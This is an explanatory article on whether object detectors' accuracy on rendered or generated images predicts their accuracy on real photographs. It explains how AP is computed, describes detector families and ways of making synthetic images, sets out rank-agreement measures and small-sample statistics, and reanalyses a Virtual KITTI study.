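# Do object detectors' results on synthetic images predict their results on real images?

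## Object detectors, synthetic images and the ways of combining them

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds objects in an image. For each object, it outputs a rectangular box, the name of a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras rely on detectors. Modern detectors are neural networks that learn from images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. Drawing these boxes is slow and expensive, and there may be hardly any photographs of rare objects.

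Synthetic images are one way around the shortage. A synthetic image is one that a graphics engine rendered from a three-dimensional scene or that a learned model generated. Researchers use such images to train detectors and, less often, to test them. In both cases accuracy on real photographs is what ultimately matters, so a score obtained with synthetic images is useful only to the extent that it predicts that accuracy.

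### Scoring a detector

Scoring a detector starts with intersection over union (IoU), the area that a predicted box and a true box share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The evaluator sets a threshold, often 0.5, and counts a prediction as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box reaches the threshold. Each true box can match only one prediction, so a second box on the same car is an error, as is a box on empty road. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found.

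Both numbers depend on how confident a prediction must be before it counts. Average precision (AP) removes that choice by going through all the confidence levels. Suppose a tiny test set contains four cars and a detector outputs five boxes, listed here from most to least confident:

| Box | Confidence | Best IoU with a true car | Correct at IoU 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
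| A | 0.95 | 0.90 (car 1) | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 (car 2) | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.10 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.80 (car 3) | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.85 (car 1 again) | no, duplicate | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after the evaluator replaces the precision at each level of recall with the highest precision available at that recall or beyond. Here precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero, because no box found the fourth car. So AP = 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875. If the evaluator raises the IoU threshold to 0.75, box B is too loosely drawn to count as a correct detection, and AP drops by almost half, to 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.375.

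Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes, and often over IoU thresholds as well. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses only the threshold 0.5. COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and papers that use it often call the result plain "AP". The way of measuring the area also varies, and some older code samples the curve at only eleven levels of recall, which would give 0.682 in the example. A synthetic score and a real score are therefore comparable only if both were computed the same way. AP uses the confidences only to sort the boxes, so halving every confidence on rendered images would not change it.

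### The detector families

Nearly every detector has a backbone, a network that turns pixels into a grid of features, and a head that turns the features into boxes. Detector families differ mostly in the head and in the rule that matches predictions to true boxes during training.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known two-stage design. In the first stage, a small network slides over the feature grid and, at each position, scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors. A typical 1000 by 600 pixel image has about 20,000 anchors. An anchor counts as a positive example if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. Any other anchor counts as background if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3, and the rest are not used in training. The second stage classifies the most promising regions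 and adjusts their boxes.

Several anchors can match one object, so a detector of this kind produces duplicates like box E. Non-maximum suppression removes them by keeping the most confident box, discarding boxes that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeating with the remaining boxes. Its settings affect the detector's score. In *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023) found that raising the minimum confidence from 0.001 to 0.05 lowered the COCO AP of the YOLOv8 detector from 52.9 to 51.2.

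One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes everywhere in a single pass. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) places default boxes over several feature grids, with fine grids for small objects and coarse ones for large objects. Any default box with an IoU above 0.5 matches the object, so one object may train several predictions at once. The YOLO family ("you only look once") also works in one pass, and is the most widely deployed in industry according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Its recent members predict from points on the feature grid instead of anchor boxes, and the usual matching rule considers only points that lie inside a true box. An object smaller than the grid spacing may contain no such point, and then it contributes nothing to training. YOLO26 fixes this, and adds a second head that learns exactly one prediction per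 object and so needs no suppression step. Its five sizes score between 40.9 and 57.5 mAP on COCO.

The third family uses transformers, networks in which every part of the input can influence every other part. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presented DETR, which outputs a fixed number of predictions, larger than the number of objects in any normal image. During training, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing of predictions with true boxes that has the best combination of class probability and box error, and the model learns to output "no object" for every unmatched prediction. DETR needs neither anchors nor suppression. It equalled Faster R-CNN on COCO overall, doing better on large objects and worse on small ones. Zhao and colleagues then built RT-DETR, a version fast enough for video, which scores 53.1 AP on COCO with a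 mid-sized backbone. *RT-DETRv4* (2025) describes a later model in that line that reaches 57.0. The best real-time models of the two families therefore score about the same on ordinary photographs, so a difference in general quality would not explain any gap between them on synthetic data.

Pre-training is common across the detector families. The original Faster R-CNN, SSD and DETR all started from backbones trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A synthetic-trained detector is trained for its task only on synthetic images, but its backbone has usually been pre-trained on many real ones. Adding pre-training on Objects365, a large detection dataset, raised RT-DETR's AP from 53.1 to 55.3. Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026), in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, trained YOLOv11 both from random weights and from weights pre-trained on COCO. When training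 began from random weights, adding synthetic images to the real training set raised mAP on photographs of potted plants by up to 30.6 percent in relative terms, but the gains were marginal when it began from COCO weights.

It is hard to say in general whether any family of detectors copes better with unfamiliar kinds of image. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), cites several studies in which transformer backbones were more robust than convolutional ones, the older type that Faster R-CNN and most YOLO models use. It also cites work in which DETR did comparatively badly on unfamiliar images, possibly because of how it matches predictions to true boxes. Transformer detectors with massive pre-training did well and those with smaller training sets did much worse, so a detector's family is a poor guide to its robustness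 unless its pre-training is also known.

### Kinds of source

A source is one way of making synthetic images, with its settings fixed, and a pool is a set of images from one source used to train one detector. The definition of a source includes the settings because changing them can change the detector's accuracy. In *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data*, Nam, Yeo and Kim (2026) made 18 pools for each of two datasets with the same image generator, varying only how long they fine-tuned it, how strictly it followed its prompt and how many steps it took per image. The detectors trained on these pools clearly differed in accuracy.

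The most literal synthetic images are rendered copies of real scenes. Someone builds a 3D model of a particular street, puts the virtual camera where the real one stood, and renders frames that correspond to the real frames. Copies take a lot of work to make, but they allow unusually clean comparisons because the objects and their positions stay the same and only the image's appearance changes.

With procedural sources, a program picks three-dimensional models and arranges them by rules (cars on roads, fruit on branches) instead of copying a particular place. It varies the light and the camera, and can render any number of images. *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026) names BlenderProc2 as the most widely used pipeline for photorealistic images of this type. Nvidia's Isaac Sim is another such platform.

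Domain randomisation abandons realism and varies textures, colours, lighting, poses and backgrounds, often to the point of absurdity, in the hope that the real world will fall within the range. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that in multiple studies more variation improved transfer to real images more than extra realism did. *From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (2026), however, observes that models trained only on randomised images typically underperform on real ones. These findings are compatible because variation can help more than realism and still leave a model underperforming on real images.

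A cheaper method is to cut objects out and paste them into photographs. The background is real, and often the object is too, but the object's lighting and edges may not match the background. *The Power of Light* (2026) reports an argument for accepting this trade-off, which is that realism matters more in the patch containing the object than in the whole image. *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026) describes Cut-and-Splat, a system that builds a three-dimensional model of an object from a video and re-renders it in a suitable pose on random backgrounds. Cut-and-Splat beat plain cut-and-paste on its developers' own benchmark, which tested outlining objects rather than drawing boxes around them.

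Generated images come from models trained on images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a network that generates images against a second network that learns to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt or a sketch of the layout. Both can produce whole images, and diffusion models can also insert an object into an existing photograph or repaint a render to look more like a photograph.

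The evidence so far is mixed on whether repainting combines the advantages of rendering and diffusion. *Diffuse the object, keep its label* describes an experiment in which Károly and Galambos rendered mushroom scenes and then repainted them with a diffusion model. A detector trained only on the repainted images reached an F1 score of 0.859 on a public benchmark (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single confidence threshold). On the experimenters' own real photographs, however, the repainted images did no better than the plain renders.

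Images from all these sources can differ from real ones in two ways, which Nam and colleagues call appearance and composition. Appearance is how the pixels look. Composition is the number, sizes and classes of the objects in an image. A randomised scene may look unrealistic but contain a realistic number of objects, while a realistic-looking diffusion image may show one large centred car where a real street has fifteen small ones.

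### Where the boxes come from

A synthetic image is no use for training or testing without true boxes, and there are three routes to them.

A rendering engine stores the position of every object in a scene, so it can compute each bounding box exactly, with no extra labelling work. These boxes still differ from the ones a person would draw. For example, an engine will box a car that is nine-tenths hidden behind a wall, while a human annotator might leave it out. Such differences can shift measured accuracy.

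For many generated images, the user gives the generator a layout of boxes, the generator draws objects into it, and the layout then serves as the label. AeroGen, a diffusion system for aerial images, works this way, and *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* reports that it improved mAP by 2.4 to 4.3 percent on three benchmarks. Nam and colleagues took the condition for each generated image from a real training image, so their pools shared a layout structure and differed in appearance. A layout is wrong as a label if the generator shifts an object, omits it or adds another.

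The remaining way to get labels is to annotate the finished image as if it were a photograph, using a detector for most of the labelling. Marian and colleagues had to do this in their study of six generators. They fine-tuned a YOLOv11 detector on real images, used it to propose boxes on the synthetic ones, corrected the boxes by hand, and discarded any image without a target object. Manual correction catches many errors, but the detectors they then trained were also YOLOv11, so any systematic error the human check missed went into the training data of a model of the same type. Skipping the correction saves most of the labour but leaves all of the detector's mistakes in the labels.

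### Four combinations of training and test data

Training images can be real or synthetic, and so can test images. That makes four combinations, each with its own practical use.

| Trained on | Tested on | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | How accurate is this detector on photographs? |
| Real | Synthetic | Can a simulated test stand in for a real one? |
| Synthetic | Real | Is this source good enough to train on? |
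| Synthetic | Synthetic | Has the detector learned this source, and does that tell anything about real images? |

Real training with a real test is the ordinary benchmark, and the other rows need it as a reference point.

Synthetic images are an appealing way to test a detector trained on real images when there are too few real test images, or when the situations of interest are too rare or dangerous to photograph. A simulator can also change one condition, such as fog, while keeping everything else the same. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that researchers have explored synthetic images far less for testing than for training, and that conclusions from a synthetic test are only as reliable as the simulation.

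The synthetic-to-real gap is the accuracy a detector loses when it is trained on synthetic images and tested on photographs. Many teams train on a mix of real and synthetic images. Marian and colleagues added synthetic images equal to 10 to 150 percent of the real training set, and Hofmeijer and colleagues describe studies in which a small number of real images substantially improved a mostly synthetic training set. Mixing is often sensible, but it makes the effect of the synthetic images harder to measure, because the real images also contribute to the score.

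When both the training and the test images are synthetic, the score takes almost no extra work to obtain, since the same source can supply new test images with bounding boxes. It is also the easiest score to misread, because a detector can do very well on new images from a simulator by relying on textures or lighting that exist only in that simulator.

The three questions people tend to confuse require different comparisons within the table. Comparing the second row with the first, for the same detectors, shows whether a synthetic test measures a finished detector correctly. Comparing the fourth row with the third shows whether more images from the same source can be used to judge a synthetic-trained detector. Researchers can check whether detectors agree on the best source using the third row alone, by training several different detectors on each of several pools, testing them all on the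 same photographs, and seeing whether the pools rank in the same order for every detector.

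## What it means for a synthetic score to predict a real one

People use "prediction" for two different claims about synthetic and real scores. Suppose a team has five trained detectors, a rendered test set and a set of photographs. The team might hope that a detector scoring 48 mAP on the renders will also score 48 on the photographs, or only that the detector that does best on the renders will also do best on the photographs. The second claim is much weaker, and it can be true even when the scores on the two sets are far apart.

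### Five claims

The strongest claim is that the two scores are equal. A weaker claim is that the real score is always the synthetic score plus a constant, or more generally that real = a + b × synthetic for fixed a and b. Knowing a and b lets us convert one score into the other, but finding them requires some real test images.

A third claim is that the scores move together when conditions change. If fog costs a detector 12 points in the simulator, real fog should cost it about as much, or at least more than rain does if that is the order in the simulator. Rendered copies of real driving videos, such as those in Virtual KITTI, allow this kind of comparison. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of models that control robots, measures it separately from ranking. For each model and each type of disturbance it computes

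sensitivity = (best score − score under this disturbance) / (best score − worst score),

where the best and worst scores are that model's own across all the disturbances. The result is 0 for the least damaging disturbance and 1 for the most damaging. A simulator can rank the models correctly and still get these sensitivities wrong, which matters to a team that wants to know what to fix.

The fourth claim is that synthetic and real tests rank detectors in the same order, which is all a team needs to choose one. The ranking may compare finished networks or training recipes. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) distinguishes these cases. In the first, an outsider tunes a model on synthetic images and releases that model. In the second, the outsider uses them only to find the best recipe, and the owner of the real images retrains with it. In an image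 classification experiment, synthetic images led to the best or second-best settings in both cases, although it was not obvious which settings were best within a group of similar models.

The fifth claim is that synthetic scores predict which source of training images gives the highest accuracy on real images when the same detector is trained on each source. A test that ranks different detectors correctly may not help with this. If each trained detector is tested on new images from its own source, the tests differ in difficulty, and a simulator that draws simple, uncluttered scenes will produce high scores however useful its images are for training.

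Exact equality would guarantee the right order of detectors. Approximate equality doesn't, and approximate equality is the most that any practical test offers. In this invented example, five detectors take a real test and two synthetic ones:

| Detector | Real mAP | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 52 | 40 | 51 |
| D2 | 51 | 30 | 49 |
| D3 | 50 | 28 | 52 |
| D4 | 49 | 27 | 48 |
| D5 | 48 | 15 | 50 |

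Test A ranks the detectors correctly, but its scores are off by between 12 and 33 points, so adding a constant would not correct them all. Test B is never off by more than 2 points, but it wrongly ranks D3 first and D5 ahead of D2. If a test can be off by up to e points in either direction, it is only certain to order two detectors correctly when their real scores differ by more than 2e. For Test B that means more than 4 points, and the best and worst detectors here are exactly 4 points apart, so its error bound does not guarantee the order of any pair.

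### Measures of agreement

Write r for a detector's real score, s for its synthetic score and k for the number of detectors. The usual measures, with their values on the invented table, are as follows (the formulas for ρ and τ assume no ties):

| Measure | Formula | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | Σ(s − r) / k | −22 | 0 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)), where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks | 1 | 0.3 |
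| Kendall's τ | (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs | 1 | 0.2 |
| Synthetic Ranking Agreement | pairs in the same order / all pairs | 1 | 0.6 |
| Regret | highest r − r of the detector with the highest s | 0 | 2 |

The errors for Test B are −1, −2, +2, −1 and +2. They average to zero, so a mean offset of zero does not show that the individual scores are right. Test B's ranks for D1 to D5 are 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3. The squared rank differences sum to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Six of the ten pairs of detectors are in the right order and four are not, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

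Many studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) used it for robot navigation and called it the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient. The correlation for Test A is 0.94 despite the large errors, because correlation ignores constant offsets and stretching of the scale. A high correlation therefore supports the second claim but not the first.

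Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2018), in *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions*, introduced Synthetic Ranking Agreement (SRA) for owners of private data who want outsiders to develop methods on a synthetic substitute. In full,

SRA = 1/(k(k − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1[(rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) > 0],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Without ties it is Kendall's τ on another scale, since τ = 2 × SRA − 1. In the original definition, s comes from a method both trained and tested on synthetic data, and r from the same method trained and tested on real data. The invented table borrows the formula for detectors that stay the same in both tests.

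Jordon and colleagues argue for counting every pair of methods, even when only the winner matters, because researchers rarely test all their options at once. They compare two or three variants, keep the best and build on it, so one wrong comparison can leave them building on a worse variant. Jordon and colleagues also warn that the resulting value depends on which methods are compared. With five sizes of one YOLO model and a single DETR, it would mostly measure whether the synthetic test can order YOLO sizes.

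None of the rank measures accounts for how much two wrongly ordered detectors differ in real performance. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore proposed Mean Maximum Rank Violation. For each item, it takes the largest real difference between that item and any other it is wrongly ordered with, then averages these differences over all items. Test B scores (2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 3)/5 = 2.2 points. Swapping two detectors that perform equally well on real images would add nothing to the score.

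Regret measures only the real accuracy lost by picking the model that scores best on synthetic data instead of the one that scores best on real data. It can be small even when the synthetic scores rank the models poorly. *Synthics* (2026) used datasets made from invented physics-like equations to choose among 20 settings of a regression model, then checked the choices on real physics equations. Datasets made from random equations led to a setting that was about tenth best on average, but the loss was only 0.009 in R², the share of variance explained, because many of the settings were almost equally good. Datasets of pure noise led to a setting near the bottom and a loss of 0.160.

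Rank correlation can also be high when regret is large, if the one serious ranking error is at the top. It is best to report both, along with the size of the differences in real-image scores.

*Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) reports an experiment in which seven types of classifier were trained on synthetic medical records, then tested both on more records from the same generator and on real ones. The score was AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. In calculations from the published averages, the synthetic test overstated AUC by 0.031 on average, with ρ = 0.54, τ = 0.24 and SRA = 0.62. It ranked a boosted-tree model first and logistic regression, the best model on real records, fourth. The regret was 0.031. The experiment used tables of records, not images, so it provides little evidence about detectors, but it shows that ρ can exceed 0.5 even when the synthetic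 test ranks more than a third of the pairs of classifiers in the wrong order.

### When the choice of source depends on the detector

The fifth claim raises a further problem, because there may be no single order of sources to predict. Let R(d, s) be the real accuracy of detector d after training on source s. It can be split into four parts:

R(d, s) = m + a(d) + b(s) + c(d, s).

Here m is the mean score over all combinations of detector and source. The detector effect a(d) is how far detector d's average over sources is above or below m, and the source effect b(s) is how far source s's average over detectors is above or below m. The detector-source interaction c(d, s) is the remainder. Any table of results can be split this way, so the formula assumes nothing about how detectors work. How well synthetic scores predict real ones depends on the size of c.

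Take two invented detectors and two sources:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 42 | 34 |
| Detector 2 | 40 | 44 |

The mean is 40. Detector 1 averages 38 and Detector 2 averages 42, so the detector effects are −2 and +2. Source 1 averages 41 and Source 2 averages 39, so the source effects are +1 and −1. Without an interaction, Detector 1 would score 39 and 37, Detector 2 would score 43 and 41, and both would score 2 points higher with Source 1. Detector 1's actual scores differ from these by +3 and −3, and Detector 2's by −3 and +3. As a result, Detector 1 scores 8 points higher with Source 1, while Detector 2 scores 4 points higher with Source 2.

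The detector effect doesn't change which source is best for a detector, because it cancels when the same detector is compared on two sources. In a two-by-two table, the two detectors have different best sources exactly when the interaction is larger in size than the source effect. Here the interaction's size is 3 and the source effect's is 1. If the interaction had been 0.5, Source 1 would have been better for both detectors, by 3 points for one and 1 point for the other.

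A smaller interaction can result from the accuracy scale. Two detectors may both score higher with the same source, but the better one gains less because it is already close to the maximum score. A different scale could remove this interaction. A reversal, in which each detector scores higher with a different source, would remain on any scale that preserves the order of scores.

A team can choose the wrong source if it compares sources with one detector and then trains another. If it tried both sources on Detector 1 because that was quick to train, then used the better one for Detector 2, it would have a regret of 4 points. This would happen even though every score in its experiment was correct and came from real photographs. Choosing by the average over both detectors would lead to the same regret. A later section covers the experimental evidence on whether detectors reverse the order of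 sources in practice.

### A theory of correct rankings from wrong data

Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023), in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*, proved that synthetic data can rank models correctly without closely resembling real data in classification with two possible labels, a simpler task than object detection.

They compare two classes of model, such as straight-line rules and curved rules. Let R₁ and R₂ be the lowest real error rates that any model in class 1 and class 2 can reach. Now pick from each class the model with the lowest error on synthetic data instead, which is what unlimited synthetic training would find, and call the real error rates of those models R̃₁ and R̃₂. The comparison is consistent if

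(R₁ − R₂)(R̃₁ − R̃₂) > 0,

so that the same class wins after either kind of training.

Synthetic data can be quite wrong and still rank two model classes correctly. Suppose the lowest real error rates they can reach are 16 percent for class 1 and 10 percent for class 2, and that training on synthetic data raises class 2's real error to 15 percent. Class 2 still ranks first, because class 1 cannot get below 16 percent whatever it trains on. The ranking holds whenever synthetic training raises the better class's error by less than the gap between the two classes' lowest error rates.

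The theorem turns this into a condition on the data. One part is about overlap. At any input, take the density of real examples divided by the density of synthetic ones. There must be constants V and d such that, for every C ≥ 1, a share of at most V × C⁻ᵈ of the real examples lies where this ratio is C or more, and at most the same share of the synthetic examples lies where it is 1/C or less. In other words, inputs that are common in one distribution and very rare in the other must themselves be uncommon. The other part is the label error δ, the root-mean-square difference between the real and synthetic probabilities of a positive label. With class 2 as the better class, the ranking is safe if

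4Kδ^q + 4δ ≤ E₁ − K × E₂^q.

E₁ and E₂ measure how far the best model in each class falls short of the best possible rule. K depends only on V and d, and q = d²/(d + 1)². As the two distributions become more alike, K and q approach 1 and the right-hand side approaches the plain gap between the classes. If class 2 contains the best possible rule and the synthetic labels are accurate, E₂ and δ are zero and the condition holds for any V and d.

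Xu and colleagues tested this in simulations with four versions of a linear classifier, training them on mixtures of real and synthetic inputs and scoring them on real data. Even when only 20 percent of the inputs followed the real distribution, the version that could express the true rule beat each of the others in all 100 repetitions. But two weaker versions whose real results were close came out in the right order in only 32 of 100 repetitions, which is worse than chance. With 80 percent real inputs, they did so in 96. The researchers also trained three networks on handwritten digits from a generator stopped early in its training, and the networks ranked in the same order as after training on real digits.

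The same work includes a case where the ranking fails although every synthetic label is correct. In a numerical version of this case, inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the positive ones have a positive label. The models use only an input's distance from zero and predict "positive" when it exceeds a threshold, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2 in class 1 but only from 1/4 to 1/3 in class 2. If 80 percent of real examples are positive, the best real error rates are 20 percent for class 1 and 35 percent for class 2. If only 20 percent of the synthetic examples are positive, synthetic training pushes both thresholds to their maximum, and the real error rates become 50 and 40 percent. Class 1 gets worse by more because its wider range lets the wrong mix of examples move its threshold further. In the terms used for images, the fault is in the composition of the synthetic set, not in the appearance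 of any single example.

All four error rates in the definition are measured on real data, so the theorem is about synthetic training and does not support using synthetic images to test object detectors. It compares model classes on one source and does not rank different sources. It also assumes that training finds the best model in each class, but a detector starts from pre-trained weights and trains on a limited pool of images, and the final model depends on the training procedure. The theorem uses error rates averaged over independent examples, whereas mAP depends on how all the boxes in the test set are ranked together.

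The overlap condition is probably the hardest to meet. Rendered images and photographs share hardly any exact pixel patterns, so the ratio of densities is extreme almost everywhere. The theorem might apply to the features inside a network if those were similar for both kinds of image, but that similarity would need to be shown for each detector. The simple argument about gaps still applies, because the larger the real difference between two detectors, the more damage from poor training data it can withstand.

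Guarantees for synthetic testing also exist, but they have been too weak to use. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) applied a bound based on total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In every setting the bound allowed for a difference in error rate of more than 0.5, so it could not guarantee any ranking. Synthetic anomalies were still useful for choosing models in the experiments, so a test without a guarantee can work, but its value has to be measured.

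### Few detectors and single training runs

Each point in such a comparison may require training a detector, so many comparisons have very few points. With so few, even a high rank correlation can be weak evidence that synthetic results predict real ones. For example, the synthetic and real orders of five items might have a rank correlation of 0.7. If the two orders were unrelated, all 120 possible orders of five items would be equally likely, and 14 of them would give a correlation of 0.7 or more: one gives 1, four give 0.9, three give 0.8 and six give 0.7. The exact one-sided p-value is therefore 14/120, or 0.117. Counting equally strong negative correlations as well doubles it to 28/120, or 0.233.

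With five items, only a perfectly matching or perfectly reversed ranking has a two-sided p-value below 0.05. With four items, no ranking does, since even perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. With ten items, a correlation of 0.7 is enough. These calculations treat the items as unrelated, so five pools from one generator, or five sizes of one detector, provide less information than five unrelated items would.

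*H2RBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark, has only four methods per task, so it pools all combinations of method and task into one correlation. This gives more points, but the correlation then also reflects differences in difficulty between tasks. If one task is easy in both simulation and reality and another is hard in both, the pooled correlation can be high even if the methods are in the wrong order within each task. *H2RBench* guards against this by also reporting a measure of ranking errors within tasks. Detection studies that pool results across datasets or object classes can have the same problem.

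The scores are also uncertain, because training a detector twice on the same pool with different random seeds gives two different results. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 mAP and one source is truly better than another by 0.5. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the worse source will score higher roughly one time in four. Averaging five runs per source reduces that to about one in seventeen. In the medical-record experiment, the standard deviations of the real scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.053 to 0.16, all larger than the regret of 0.031. Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, a report for the Royal Society, write that in model selection, rankings from synthetic data are noisy, and any test of whether one method is really better should allow for that.

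Noise can produce a high correlation when there are only a few points, but it also lowers the correlation that a perfect synthetic test would achieve, because two sets of real scores would not agree perfectly either. The fair comparison for a synthetic test is therefore the agreement between two real tests, or between two sets of training runs scored on the same photographs.

Measuring the detector-source interaction requires repeated runs. With one run per combination, c(d, s) contains both the true interaction and random variation from that run, and no calculation can separate them. An apparent reversal of 1 point between two sources might vanish with a new random seed, and one of 8 points probably would not, but without repeated runs a reader has to guess how much the scores vary by chance.

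## Testing real-trained detectors on synthetic scenes

In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues took two detectors trained on photographs and tested them on real and synthetic images of the same places, in nine settings. Few other detection studies report this comparison in enough detail for readers to redo the calculations.

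### Five copied streets

The detectors were YOLOv8n and YOLOv8l, a small and a large version of the same model. Both were trained only on COCO, so their training data included no images of the test streets or from the simulator. The real images came from KITTI, a benchmark filmed from a car in and around Karlsruhe. The synthetic images came from Virtual KITTI 2, which contains rendered copies of five KITTI videos. Fokkinga and colleagues scored detections of cars, trucks and buses, and set the IoU threshold at 0.25, so even a loosely drawn box counted as correct. They computed AP for each frame and averaged it over the frames of a scene.

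| Scene | YOLOv8n, real | YOLOv8n, copy | YOLOv8l, real | YOLOv8l, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01, crowded urban area | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 02, urban road and busy intersection | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 06, intersection, mostly still camera | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 18, forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 20, highway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Scene 18 is the easiest and scene 02 the hardest in every column. The study reports no rank correlation, but Spearman's ρ between the real and copied scene orders, calculated from its table, is 0.7 for both detectors. The orders differ only because of scene 06, which ranks fourth on the photographs and second on the copies. With only five scenes, two unrelated orders would agree at least this well about one time in nine. The second detector adds little evidence, since it has the same design and training images as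 the first and was tested on the same frames.

Fokkinga and colleagues also ran three significance tests on each pair of averages. The unpaired t-test compares the two means, the paired t-test compares each photograph with its copy, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the distributions of per-frame scores. An asterisk marks a p-value below their threshold of 0.025.

| Scene | YOLOv8n: unpaired | YOLOv8n: paired | YOLOv8n: KS | YOLOv8l: unpaired | YOLOv8l: paired | YOLOv8l: KS |
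|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | <0.001* | <0.001* | <0.001* | <0.001* | <0.001* | <0.001* |
| 02 | 0.373 | 0.137 | 0.743 | 0.484 | 0.014* | 0.525 |
| 06 | 0.024* | 0.008* | 0.007* | 0.224 | 0.031 | 0.330 |
| 18 | 0.086 | 0.006* | 0.330 | 0.145 | <0.001* | 0.054 |
| 20 | <0.001* | <0.001* | <0.001* | 0.004* | <0.001* | <0.001* |

Scenes 01 and 20 fail every test. The other results in the table are harder to interpret. In scene 02, YOLOv8l averages 0.50 on both versions, but the paired test still finds a significant difference because, with hundreds of matched frames, it can detect a gap too small to matter. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so there are fewer independent observations than frames, and the p-values are probably too low. A high p-value also does not show that two scores are equal. A team would do better to decide in advance how large an error it can accept.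 If the limit were 0.03 AP, the synthetic copies would pass in five of the ten cases, based on the rounded averages.

### What the labels do to the score

The copies of scenes 01 and 20 contain many more labelled objects than the photographs do. The study gives the counts below for YOLOv8l, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Scene | Labelled objects (real / copy) | False positives (real / copy) | Missed objects (real / copy) | Recall (real / copy) |
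|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 2,898 / 5,327 | 3,028 / 913 | 345 / 1,681 | 0.88 / 0.68 |
| 02 | 1,226 / 1,417 | 1,099 / 524 | 403 / 473 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| 06 | 762 / 747 | 571 / 211 | 163 / 147 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| 18 | 1,413 / 1,413 | 1,022 / 267 | 114 / 89 | 0.92 / 0.94 |
| 20 | 6,404 / 8,535 | 4,551 / 1,915 | 1,350 / 2,774 | 0.79 / 0.67 |

People labelled the photographs, while the graphics engine labelled the copies and included vehicles that a person would skip. In scene 01, the copies therefore have 2,429 more labelled objects, and the detector misses 1,336 more objects on them than on the photographs. It produces more than three times as many false positives on the photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues found that some of the false positives on the photographs were good boxes around partly hidden cars that the KITTI annotators had left unlabelled.

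One hidden car is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a frame contains four cars in plain view and a fifth behind a van, with only a strip of its roof showing. The annotator skips the fifth car, so the photograph has four labels. The engine knows the car is there, so the copy has five. The detector finds the four visible cars in both images, and everything then depends on the fifth:

| What the detector does with the hidden car | AP on the photograph | AP on the copy |
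|---|---|---|
| Misses it | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Finds it, with its lowest confidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Finds it, with its highest confidence | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the detector misses the car. This doesn't lower the score on the photograph, where the car has no label, but it limits recall on the copy to four out of five. In the second row, the extra box is a false positive on the photograph, but it ranks below all four correct boxes and so doesn't lower the score. Finding the car lowers the real score only in the third row, where the false positive ranks first and limits precision to 0.80. Detectors are rarely most confident about a strip of roof, so the first two rows should be the usual cases. That would explain how scene 01 can have both far more false positives and a higher AP on the photographs.

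(The study's printed formula describes AP as plain precision averaged over classes. The counts don't fit that, since YOLOv8l's overall precision in scene 01 is 0.46 on the photographs and 0.80 on the copy, the reverse of the reported AP. The published values behave like ordinary AP.)

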